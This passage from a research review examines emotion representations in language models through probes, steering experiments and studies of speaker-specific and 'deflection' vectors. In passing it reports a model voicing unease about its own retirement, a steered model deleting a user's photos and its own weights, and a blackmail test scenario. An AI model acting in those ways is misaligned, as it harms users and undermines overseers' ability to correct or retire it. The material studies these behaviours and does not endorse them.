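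The 77% figure alone is not enough to choose between these explanations, because Bollepally and colleagues computed the averages for messages and replies by giving each text to the model separately, outside the conversation. When the model processed a reply, it had no access to the user's message, so it could represent the user's fury only if the reply itself conveyed it. The fall therefore measures a difference in tone between the messages and the replies, not whether the model could still represent the user's emotion while it was writing.

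Some of the difference may even be due to vocabulary. A furious person and a medical assistant use different words, and that alone could lower the similarity. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found, much as Hollowell did, that the emotion of a story that never names it can be identified from the story's words without their context. In the Llama study, a classifier based only on word frequencies identified the emotion in 54.6% of the held-out descriptions, compared with 63.6% for the best probe. A simpler classifier, which chose the emotion whose average activity in the model was nearest, was correct for 52.1%. Its method is closer to the one used for the similarity scores.

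Bollepally and colleagues also took readings at each token while the model wrote its reply in the full conversation, and these readings too declined towards the end. They are better evidence about what the model represents as it writes, but the model's instructions were to finish by rating, from 1 to 5, how emotional the user's situation was. If the measured tokens include this rating, part of the decline may reflect the switch from a sympathetic sentence to a number.

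The differences between emotions suggest that the model is more likely to be replacing the user's emotion with one suited to its reply than losing track of the user. A general failure to track the user should affect gratitude and hope as well as anger, but the similarity for those two vectors held steady or rose. A medical assistant has more reason to share a patient's hope than their fury. Sofroniew and colleagues found a related pattern in the geometry of their vectors for the two speakers, where high arousal in one tended to go with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47). They found no such pattern for valence (r = 0.07), whereas in Llama the positive emotions were the ones that lasted. They warn that the arousal pattern could partly come from the way Claude wrote the dialogues.

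The "grateful" result may be less impressive than it looks, though. In one opening message with that label, the user says only that their car broke down on the way to work, so the gratitude presumably comes later in the original conversation. A high "grateful" similarity in the replies might reflect an assistant's usual polite and supportive language more than any recognition of the user's feelings. The ten emotions also did not include "calm", "loving" or "sympathetic", so the measurements could show a decline in the user's emotion but not the emotion most likely to replace it.

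Bollepally and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be answering anger with calm, as a supportive listener would, or its training and the medical prompt may have given it a general preference for positive or neutral language. The human listeners' replies in EmpatheticDialogues would provide a useful comparison. If they caused a similar fall, the change would be a normal part of a sympathetic conversation, but if they stayed closer to the user's anger, the model would look unusually bland.

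Even then, blandness would not mean that the model had failed to recognise the anger. Under both explanations, the model could represent the user's anger accurately and still write a cheerful reply. The operative emotion would then have changed, as the account predicts, but the reply could still be poor.

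## Whose emotion is represented?

If Ana is furious and Ben is calm, a model that continues their story needs to track which emotion belongs to whom. It could keep a separate set of directions for each character, including one for the Assistant. Or it could use the same set for everyone and activate the directions that match a character's emotion when the text turns to that character.

### Two people in one sentence

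Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios that each begin with "A is [emotion] but B is [emotion]" and then mention both people again. An invented example is "My sister is furious but my friend is calm. I'm seeing my sister at noon and my friend at six."

The vectors matching the emotion words had high readings at those words from the early layers onward, which is unsurprising because the words name the emotions. At a later "her" referring to the calm friend, however, the "calm" reading was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

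The word "her" has no emotional meaning. If the emotion vectors responded to any nearby emotion word, the vectors for both emotions would rise, and if they followed the most recent emotion word, they would be wrong when the text returned to the person mentioned first. The model must have identified whom the pronoun refers to and retrieved that person's emotion, probably through attention.

The scenarios name the emotions, however, and a model could presumably also match each person to the right job in "My sister is a dentist but my friend is a plumber." The result shows that readings can follow the right person, but not that the model has a mechanism specific to emotions or that it would assign them correctly if it had to infer them from behaviour.

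### Separate vectors for the two speakers

In a conversation, each speaker's emotion also matters during the other's turn. To answer an angry customer well, a model needs to represent the customer's anger while it writes calm sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had Claude write dialogues of six to ten exchanges between a person and an AI, on the same 100 topics as the stories. They assigned each speaker a random emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI, and told Claude not to name either emotion. They then labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", as in an ordinary chat.

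Each emotion now has four vectors, because it can belong to either speaker and the researchers can measure it on either speaker's turns.

| | Measured on the Human's turns | Measured on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The random pairing lets the researchers separate the two emotions. For example, they measure how the Human's anger affects activity on the Assistant's turns by averaging that activity across all dialogues with an angry Human. The Assistants in these dialogues have different emotions, such as boredom, pride and fear, which should largely average out.

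The vectors matched along the diagonals of the table. The vector for the Human's anger on the Human's turns closely resembled the one for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns, and the two other-speaker vectors resembled each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity near zero. If the model stored emotions by individual, the vectors in each row would match instead, because the Human's anger would have the same vector whoever was speaking.

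This arrangement lets one token carry both emotions without mixing them up. Suppose p is the present-speaker vector for anger, q is the other-speaker vector for anger, and both have length 1. A slightly annoyed Assistant is answering a furious user, and the activity is

x = 1p + 5q

If p and q are orthogonal, the readings are 1 for the Assistant's anger and 5 for the user's. If their cosine similarity were 0.8, the reading for the Assistant's anger would be 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so the Assistant would look almost as angry as the user.

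The vectors from stories are more similar to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. A low reading on the story vector for "sad" during a reply is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the user's sadness, because it may be representing it along the other-speaker vector. This could also be happening in the Llama replies that Bollepally and colleagues studied, where similarity to the user's emotion fell, but nobody has looked for other-speaker vectors in that model.

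The vectors are arranged the same way relative to one another in both sets. If "afraid" is close to "panicked" and far from "joyful" in one set, it is in the other too.

The other-speaker vectors also seem to represent how someone might react to the other person's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering Claude's replies to the message "Hi, Claude." Claude pleaded for help when steered with the present-speaker vector for "afraid", but told the user "You're safe" when steered with the other-speaker vector. The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. The present-speaker vectors closest to that vector are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36.

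Other cases are harder to interpret. The present-speaker vectors closest to the vector for another speaker's happiness include "disgusted" and "horrified", and several of the steered replies make little sense. Steering with the other-speaker vector for "surprised" made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

### No sign of a set reserved for the Assistant

Sofroniew and colleagues then replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and recomputed the vectors. They presented the dialogues both on their own and as part of a story told by the Assistant. Both versions gave vectors very similar to the originals.

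The model therefore seems to distinguish speakers much as the words "I" and "you" do. Who these words refer to depends on who is speaking, and they work for any two speakers. If the model had emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, the Assistant's present-speaker vectors should have differed from the Human's, and changing the labels should have made a difference.

The dialogues are the main weakness of this argument. The AI in them is a character with a randomly chosen emotion, which may not suit the topic. It may be infatuated, for example, during a conversation about a delayed flight. Claude rarely writes like this when it answers real users. If Claude has a representation that is active only when it writes as itself, that representation might stay inactive while it reads such a script, and vectors computed from the script would not capture it.

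Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that every character may have seemed to have equal status partly because the study used synthetic text rather than the model's own replies. They don't rule out that their method missed representations specific to the Assistant. Claude's own replies would be better material, but they would contain few examples of emotions such as rage or spite, so the full set of vectors would be difficult to compute.

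### What assistant training changes

Post-training could change how often the Assistant expresses each emotion without giving the Assistant its own emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of the base model with the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, suggests such a change.

Emotion readings followed a similar overall pattern in the two models, correlating at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. But the finished model had higher readings for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and lower readings for "exuberant", "playful" and "enthusiastic", as well as "spiteful" and "obstinate". Training seems to have moved the Assistant away from both gushing and hostility.

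The shift was nearly the same for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), which suggests a general change in how the Assistant speaks.

In one prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because Claude understands them better, and hopes Claude won't object. The base model writes that it is "honored by your trust" before raising a concern, while the finished model writes directly that the user's isolation is worrying. At the colon, "empathetic" and "loving" were high in both models, but the finished model had higher readings for "weary" and "gloomy" and lower readings for "elated" and "jealous".

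Another prompt asks how Claude feels about the possibility that Anthropic will retire it. The base model responds that it would accept the decision. The finished model responds that if it has something like continuous experience, there is "something unsettling about obsolescence". Its "brooding" reading is much higher than the base model's, and its "cheerful" and "self-confident" readings are much lower.

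These results are consistent with the Assistant using a shared set of vectors in its own way. They don't rule out that post-training created new vectors, because the researchers measured both models with the same vectors and assumed that these had kept their meaning.

### Reactions to the user's message

A different method suggests that post-training does give the Assistant a special status. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, uses a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts so that the direction reflects a general tendency rather than one particular context. At any token, they can list the words that the model's activity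 most strongly promotes, even if the model never says them.

The researchers used the lens on the message from a delighted user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens's top words for the finished model included "safe" at the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the higher one. For the base model, they included "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the warning words appear in the base model only once it begins to write the reply.

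The user doesn't know about the danger, so the warning cannot be the user's own thought. It resembles the reaction the Assistant is about to express. The difference likely arises because a base model has to predict the user's next word, whereas a finished assistant doesn't, since users write their own messages. It can therefore use the tokens in those messages to prepare its reply.

This complicates the idea that readings on a user's turn represent the user's emotion. The "terrified" reading may have risen during the same cheerful message because the Assistant's fearful reaction was already forming before its turn.

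The researchers also tested nine messages in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. They looked for the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". Both models favoured these words during the reply, but while processing the message, the finished model favoured them more strongly than the base model did.

This is weaker evidence for an emotion that belongs to the Assistant. "Grief" and "loss" also describe the user's situation, and "sorry" may simply be a likely word in the model's reply. In the Tylenol case, "dangerous" is more a judgement than an emotion. The experiments also don't test whether the Assistant's sympathy has a different direction from a fictional nurse's sympathy. They show that the Assistant's reactions appear earlier after post-training, which is compatible with all characters sharing the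 same emotion vectors.

The finished model distinguishes Claude from other characters in some respects. When a system prompt told it to play one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turns. These words didn't rank highly when it spoke as Claude, and they never did in the base model. In another test, the researchers made the reply begin by choosing an option that Claude disfavours, such as cheaper food over better animal welfare. The word "BUT" then became prominent, much more than when the reply gave another person a preference that obviously didn't suit them. But these signals concern Claude's role and preferences, not its emotions.

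### A pain direction and its target

The best evidence for an emotion-like representation tied to the model itself comes from Tagliabue and colleagues. They wrote 200 sentences. Half were about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, such as grief, humiliation or repeated failure, and half were controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They added "I feel:" to each sentence and recorded the model's activity at the colon. To find the pain direction, they subtracted the average activity for the controls from the average for the pain sentences and removed the main components of the control activity.

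They made one version of the direction from template sentences and another from more natural sentences, for each of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With the natural sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00. Sentences that described an injury but said the person felt no pain scored above the other controls but well below the pain sentences, so the direction responds to more than injury.

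Next, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations. In 220 of them, the user mistreats or pressures the model, for instance by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, threatening to shut it down, or trying to make it doubt what it knows. In another 100, the user is suffering, and the remaining 100 are neutral. They took readings just before the model replies. They later added 60 messages that praise, comfort or reassure the model. In the table, 0 is a model's average over the 420 conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

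| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |
| Kindness towards the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |

In all 25 models, the pain reading was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. On average, the fear, negative emotion and sadness readings were higher for the user's suffering, but the negative emotion direction responded almost equally to both kinds of conversation, with a difference of only 0.06.

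Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers built the directions. They subtracted fear, negative emotion and bad events from the pain direction, but compared the other directions only with neutral text. A conversation full of fear and bad news could therefore lower the pain reading, which might help explain why the user's suffering scored below casual chat. The subtraction is less likely to explain the whole gap, since harm to the model also raised fear and negative emotion. Measuring the 420 conversations with a pain direction built only by comparison with neutral text would show how much difference the subtraction makes.

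The pain reading also varies with the type of harm. Gaslighting had the highest, at 0.85. Shutdown threats reached only 0.23 on pain but 0.70 on fear, which makes sense if the pain direction represents present harm more than future danger. The lowest reading, −1.43, was for users in physical pain, such as from a migraine or a broken arm. The two main groups of conversations differ in content as well as in target, because the model receives insults and pressure while the user has grief, abuse and illness.

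Tagliabue and colleagues ran three controls for wording:

- They built the same direction from four sets of word embeddings, which ignore context. The gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was between −0.44 and 0.30, compared with 1.03 in the language models.
- They used the kind messages to check whether the direction responds to any remark aimed at "you". These scored 0.46 below the harmful ones.
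- They turned insults into self-insults, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Across three types of hostile message, the average pain reading fell by 0.39 to 0.51, about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. Fear fell by only about 0.2.

The target of the harm clearly matters, but these controls suggest that it accounts for only part of the gap. Even the kind messages scored 0.57 above those about the user's suffering, more than half of the full gap of 1.03. Much of the gap may therefore depend on whether a message is about the person addressed or about the user's troubles.

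### The button experiment and its replication

If the direction represents something like the model's own pain, strengthening it might make the model seek relief. To test this, Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop them from automatically denying that they have feelings, then steered them while they chose between two buttons. One button supposedly relieved the model's pain but sometimes made someone else worse off, and the other might do nothing or help the user.

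The 32-billion-parameter model seemed to respond to whether steering was on, regardless of what the vector represented. When the relief button also caused harm, the two larger models pressed it again in 24% to 72% of trials if the first press had stopped the steering, and in 88% to 97% if it hadn't. This looked like relief-seeking, but steering with a random vector produced almost the same difference. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 with a random one.

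J. E. Allchin, A. E. Allchin and J. J. Allchin replicated and extended the experiment in September 2026. Their paper, *Steering, not relief-seeking*, also concludes that the choices don't depend on a promise of relief, as Tagliabue and colleagues report. In the current version of the original study, the steered 32-billion-parameter model pressed a relief button with no downside less often than the unsteered model did (56% versus 86%).

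The pain vector did have a large effect on harmful choices. With the vector added, the same model chose to delete the user's family photos and poems rather than their spam folder 94% of the time, compared with 19% for a random vector and never without steering. It also chose to delete its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, rather than turn on a lamp 88% of the time. We would not expect this from a signal that protects the model from harm. The researchers suggest that the behavior may resemble the passivity of animals that cannot escape pain.

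A simpler possibility is that steering draws the model towards whichever button mentions serious harm. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. They don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

It is also unclear whether the pain direction affects behaviour without steering. The researchers gave the model 140 conversations in which the user had mistreated it, and in 560 choices it never deleted the photos. Removing the direction left replies to hostile messages essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. That result is hard to interpret because the models' replies showed little distress to begin with.

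The replication therefore weakens the case that the direction works like pain. It doesn't affect the difference between harm to the model and the user's suffering, because that result comes from separate conversations without steering.

### The model or the next speaker

In an ordinary chat, the user addresses the Assistant and the Assistant speaks next, so a direction that appears to respond to harm aimed at the model might actually respond to harm aimed at whoever is about to reply.

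Tagliabue and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles. They rewrote the conversations so that the harms could apply to anyone, gave the user's lines to the Assistant, and took readings at the point where the user was about to reply. Harm to the user now scored 0.46 and the Assistant's suffering scored −0.52. Harm scored higher than suffering in all 25 models, as it had before the swap.

They also gave the next speaker nine different identities, including Claude, Marie Curie, a talking dog and a teapot. Harm scored between 0.57 and 0.60 for all of them. In a separate test with the original conversations, harms that apply only to an AI, such as shutdown threats, scored 0.09 lower when the speaker was a human, an animal or an object than when it was an AI. This small difference could reflect something specific to AI, but it appeared in only 16 of the 25 models.

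The gap became much smaller when the same lines were part of a book the user was writing, where the harm was aimed at a fictional character and the model was about to reply to the author. In the unstandardised readings, the typical gap was 22% of its usual size, although the fictional frame also reduced the variation between conversations by almost half.

These results are consistent with a direction that represents harm to the next speaker. The original sentences also support this reading, since the natural pain sentences averaged 0.84 in the first person but −0.07 in the third person. In the invented example "I lost my sister. I feel:", the human in pain is also the next speaker. But when a user finishes a message about their broken arm, the next speaker is the assistant, which is not injured.

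On this interpretation, the pain direction resembles the present-speaker vectors in Claude, because both depend on a position in the conversation that different characters can occupy. The interpretation also fits the fear results, since a good reply to someone with a medical emergency might well sound alarmed but wouldn't sound as if the Assistant were in pain.

Tagliabue and colleagues consider the question open. A model may not fully adopt an identity after one line of introduction, and some base models kept repeating "I am Maria." A model could also treat every reply as its own, whatever name is on it.

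A three-way conversation would help distinguish the possibilities. Suppose Ana insults Ben, and the next label is either "Ben:" or "Carla:". If the direction tracks harm to the next speaker, the reading should be high at the colon after Ben's name and low at the colon after Carla's. If it tracks any harm in the conversation, the reading should be high at both. Researchers could then give the Assistant's role to Ben in one version and to Carla in another. A representation used only for the Assistant should respond to the insult only when Ben has that role.

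## Is there a lasting emotional state?

Claude's emotion readings rise and fall with the text, so they show no sign of a lasting state. But the vectors behind those readings come from passages full of emotion, so they may miss a mood that a speaker isn't showing. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe to look for unexpressed moods.

### A probe for unexpressed emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues used five kinds of dialogue and 15 emotions. Each dialogue starts with a short preamble that describes a character's situation and gives their emotion. In some dialogues the character then shows that emotion, and in others the character hides it or talks about something else. The researchers recorded Claude's activity on the character's turns, trained one logistic regression classifier on all five kinds of dialogue together, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data. Random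 guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

| After the preamble, the character | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| talks in a way that fits the emotion | 0.713 |
| displays a different emotion | 0.760 |
| has a conversation about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| tells a story about people with a different emotion | 0.760 |
| discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

Sofroniew and colleagues rejected the probe despite its good scores, because it failed on other text. When they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The story vectors do better on this kind of test. In Hollowell's check of Gemma, most of the top passages were emotionally appropriate, even though the single highest-scoring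 token often wasn't.

The content of the top passages is weaker evidence against this probe than it would be against a story vector, because a probe for hidden grief might correctly pick out a dull paragraph about train times if the speaker had lost a parent a page earlier. The low readings are stronger evidence against it, since people in novels and conversations often hide what they feel.

The accuracies are themselves a reason for doubt. A probe for a character's emotion should do best when the character shows it, but this one did better in three of the four conditions where the character doesn't. The exception is the neutral topic. In the other four conditions, a language model wrote the preamble and the dialogue together, so the emotion could have affected the wording of every line. For the neutral topic, the researchers added a preamble to existing unemotional dialogues, so the emotion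 could not have influenced the conversation, and accuracy was about half as high. A classifier that used only the words of the character's turns would show how much of the difference comes from the emotion's effect on the wording.

An accuracy of 0.386 is still nearly six times chance, and wording cannot explain it. But the preamble states the emotion outright, and attention can copy information from the preamble to any later token. A probe for the character's job or home town might do just as well if the preamble mentioned those. The result shows that some information about the preamble reaches the neutral conversation, but without that comparison we can't tell whether Claude keeps an emotion active in a way that it doesn't keep other facts.

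### Emotion deflection

The dialogues with hidden emotions also led to an unexpected finding. In one dialogue, Cameron has again missed out on a promotion and is privately desperate, because the money was meant to cover medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the winner will do well. Sofroniew and colleagues paired each of the 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed one, and used 100 dialogues per pair, or 21,000 in total. They then computed a vector for each hidden emotion with the same method they had used for the stories, averaging over the character's turns.

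These vectors are usually most active where a person brushes off an emotion that the situation makes likely, for example with "I am not angry" or "it's okay". Sofroniew and colleagues call them emotion deflection vectors. If they represented private feelings instead, they should be active whenever someone has such a feeling. The vectors for negative emotions still raise the scores of words for the hidden emotion, so they carry its meaning. Those for positive emotions are harder to interpret, perhaps because people rarely have a reason to hide joy.

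Steering shows how deflecting an emotion differs from not having it. In one prompt, David's grandmother has just died and a friend offers help. Without steering, David says he feels lost without her. Adding the sadness deflection vector makes him insist that he is fine and just needs to be alone. Subtracting the ordinary "sad" vector instead makes him say he is glad to see his friend and "really excited about this".

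The two kinds of vector also point in very different directions. A deflection vector partly resembles the vectors for the emotions that people display instead, so the one for anger is somewhat similar to those for "docile" and "hurt". But about 80% of each deflection vector's length remained after the researchers removed the main components of the story vectors, which account for 99% of the story vectors' variance.

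Some readings come from Claude's own replies. When a user calls Claude useless or threatens to have it shut down, the anger deflection reading rises during Claude's calm answer, while the ordinary "angry" reading does not. The deflection reading stays low when a user describes an injustice, such as a neighbour who has beaten his children for years, because Claude openly expresses its negative reaction.

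The evidence supports the claim that Claude represents anger as a natural response to a rude user's insult and represents its own reply as not expressing that anger. This is a weaker claim than that Claude is angry and hides it. A novelist also represents unexpressed anger when writing a betrayed character who says "It's fine." Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the deflection vectors in a test where Claude can blackmail an executive, and the effects on the rate of blackmail were modest or insignificant. A vector for suppressed anger would probably have had a larger effect. The interpretation is incomplete because the deflection vectors also respond to some messages of strong praise, and nobody has explained why.

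The deflection vectors respond at the moment of denial, so they are as local as the story vectors and are not the lasting state the researchers were looking for. They add to the operative-emotion account, since an emotion can be relevant to the next words because the speaker is avoiding it. They also mean that a flat "angry" reading doesn't prove the model has no representation of anger at that point.

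### How attention could replace a mood

Sofroniew and colleagues concede that the search could have missed a state that is non-linear or stored in the attention keys and values.

At every token, each attention head computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream. The query describes what the present token is looking for, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is what the head copies if the two match. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that the head at token *i* puts on an earlier token *j* is

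A(*i*, *j*) = exp(q(*i*) · k(*j*)) / sum over all tokens *m* up to *i* of: exp(q(*i*) · k(*m*))

where q is the query and k is the key. A close match between query and key produces a large weight.

In the example of the user whose dog died and who wants a list of planets, suppose one head's value at "died" would add 6 to the "sad" reading if the head put all its weight there. While the model lists the planets, the head's queries match other keys, so the weight on "died" is 0.01 and the head adds only 0.06 to the reading at "Jupiter". When the model begins a closing sentence to the user after the list, the weight on "died" rises to 0.7 and the head adds 4.2. A probe at "Jupiter" would find almost no sadness, although the information was available at "died" the whole time.

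Models seem to store other facts in a similar way. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined texts about beakers of coloured liquid and found that information about each beaker was located roughly in the tokens that mention it, though how strictly this held varied with the model and the data. This fits what Sofroniew and colleagues observed in Claude, where the representation of a person's emotion returned at a later "her".

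If a linear probe finds no emotion in the residual stream at neutral tokens, the model may still store one in the keys and values of earlier tokens. A thorough search would have to cover these across all heads and layers.

But calling a stored emotion a lasting state would make the term almost meaningless, because the model stores keys and values for every token, including the dog's breed and the word "the", and never changes them once computed. If the user later writes that the vet made a mistake and the dog is alive, the key and value at "died" stay the same, and the model has to record the correction at the new tokens. The stored emotion is closer to a diary entry than to a mood, which can lift or fade. To count as a mood, the stored emotion would have to affect what happens in between, such as how the model writes about Jupiter.

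To separate these possibilities, researchers could let the model read the conversation up to the end of the part about the planets, then block attention from the closing sentence to the opening message. If the closing sympathy disappeared, the model had been retrieving the death directly from the opening message. If the sympathy remained, the tokens in between must have carried the information, which would be somewhat closer to a lasting state.

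### Emotional information hundreds of tokens later

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, report much longer persistence. They assembled about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts and labelled each with one of six basic emotions or as neutral. They sent some of these as user messages to two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, which wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. They then tested whether a small non-linear network could identify the emotion of the user's message from the model's activity at a single token of the reply.

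The user's emotion remained detectable hundreds of tokens into the reply, though accuracy fell with distance. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded sooner. Zhang and Zhong describe the internal states as persistent, but add that this doesn't mean the model feels anything.

Zhang and Zhong measured the persistence of information about emotion, which doesn't require a persistent emotional state. A reply to a frightened user might still be explaining how to breathe through a panic attack at token 300. A reader could guess from that sentence alone that the user was afraid, and the network might be doing the same thing. In the Llama study by Bollepally and colleagues, the replies alone often revealed the user's emotion. Zhang and Zhong have no comparison with the replies alone, so we can't tell how much the network's activity reveals beyond the reply's words.

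The tone of the replies also suggests that the network detects information more than a mood. Zhang and Zhong had a larger model judge which emotion each reply expressed. Without special instructions, Qwen3-4B answered 81% of joyful messages with joy but only 18% of angry messages with anger. Yet anger lasted longer than joy, when joy should last longer if the network were detecting an emotion that the model had caught from the user. Zhang and Zhong plausibly suggest that an assistant stays calming or explanatory for a long time after an angry message but quickly moves on from good news. If so, the network is detecting how the assistant deals with anger.

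Their method has other weaknesses. The network receives the token's position as well as the activity, so it can use a different rule at each distance. Success at tokens 10 and 300 therefore doesn't show that the same representation was present at both. Position could also hint at the emotion. If joyful messages tend to get short replies, few of those replies reach token 300, and the network could score well on anger there just by guessing it more often. A language model assigned the emotion labels, and some are doubtful. One message labelled as sad reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

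### Ten-turn conversations

A mood should be easier to find in a long conversation, where it has time to build up. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied eight open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as baking sourdough, and 40 were meant to evoke a particular state, such as a new baby in the family or a rough performance review.

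They built probes for four states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). To make the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer 20 neutral questions twice, once under a system prompt that told it to be happy and once under one that told it to be sad. They took the difference in average activity and rescaled it so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate. To check the probes, they steered each model towards each end and asked another model which reply sounded happier, more interested, and so on. It chose the intended reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state.

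After every reply, they also asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was "right now". They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question never affected later turns. The table gives averages over the eight models. A link of 0.33 means that when the reading is one standard deviation higher, the rating is 0.33 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for changes over the conversation.

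| State | Change in reading from turn 1 to turn 10 (standard deviations) | Change in self-rating (points) | Link between rating and reading before the question | Link after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.63 | +0.70 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −0.51 | +0.86 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −0.33 | +0.46 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.64 | +0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The readings clearly drift, but not necessarily because a mood is developing. Much of the change occurs between the first and second turns. Without the first turn, the fall in wellbeing shrinks to 0.17 standard deviations and the change in focus is no longer significant. The text also changes during a conversation, from opening requests to follow-up questions and details, so the readings would drift even if the model responded afresh to each message.

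Readings at the start of one reply are better evidence of continuity, because they partly predict those at the start of the next. The median correlation was 0.50 after Martorell and Bianchi subtracted the average for each turn, so the general drift cannot explain it. But the topic of the conversation can. A conversation about a bad performance review, for example, will probably have low happiness readings at turns four and five because both turns are about the review. The operative-emotion account would therefore predict the same correlation.

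We can only distinguish a mood from a topic when the conversation leaves the topic, as it does when the rating question is inserted. Martorell and Bianchi compared the start of the model's real next reply with the start of its answer to the inserted question, both from the same point in a conversation. If a mood outlasted the topic, conversations with high readings in the real reply should also have high readings in the answer. The median correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.15 when the inserted question asked how long the previous reply had been, which has nothing to do with feelings.

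This result counts against a lasting state, but the test is crude. The questions demand a single digit, which is quite unlike ordinary conversation. Readings taken as the model was about to answer typically varied only a fifth as much as those at the start of a normal reply, so they could miss a state that was still there. Martorell and Bianchi also never continued a conversation after the question to see whether the old readings came back with the old topic, which would have suggested retrieval by attention. A less disruptive test would have the user ask for a cake recipe in the middle of a conversation about the performance review and measure the readings during the recipe.

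### What the rating question changes

The inserted question also shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of the next ordinary reply. The median shift was the same whether the question was about feelings or about length. The interest reading fell by an average of 5.27 standard deviations after the question about feelings and 5.23 after the one about length.

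Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state disturbs it, and they compare this with evidence that reporting an emotion can change people's physiological response to it. The equal effects of the two questions point to a more mundane cause. Both questions use the same template, which tells the model to output only a number. The system prompt behind the "bored" end of the interest probe also asks for minimal replies, so the probe may be responding to the brevity of the coming one-digit answer. Asking the same questions but allowing a full sentence would test this.

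Whatever the cause, a reading taken after the question is a poor guide to the reading before it. This matters because the ratings follow the later reading more closely. Where there was a significant positive link, the reading before the question explained on average 2.0% of the variance in the rating, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. These averages overstate the link because they leave out most of the weak results. Of the 32 combinations of model and state, only 13 had a significant positive link before the question, and 19 had one after it.

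The stronger link after the question may not involve an emotional state. At that token the model is computing the digit it is about to write, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the activity could partly represent that digit. A model could also use attention to retrieve its earlier state when it answers, but they found no strong evidence of this.

The ratings are also not very specific to the state they are meant to measure. A rating had its strongest link with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and we would expect about 8 if the four probes were interchangeable. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also linked to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38), nearly as strongly as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models separated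 themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings weren't more specific to each state.

Steering gave the most favourable result for self-ratings. Adding a probe's direction changed the rating in the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the two opposite settings, so the models seem to use these directions when producing a rating. But random directions also had some effect. Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 of them in the two smallest LLaMA models, and only four of the eight probe effects were larger than every random one.

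Anthropic has made a similar comparison for Claude. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) compares numeric ratings of sentiment with emotion probe readings and reports at most moderate correlations. Anthropic took the probe readings only after asking the question. In the open models, the link between ratings and probe readings was strongest at that point, but the readings there had little relation to the readings from before the question. So even a high correlation would not have shown that Claude's rating described a state that existed before the question.

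### Injected pain

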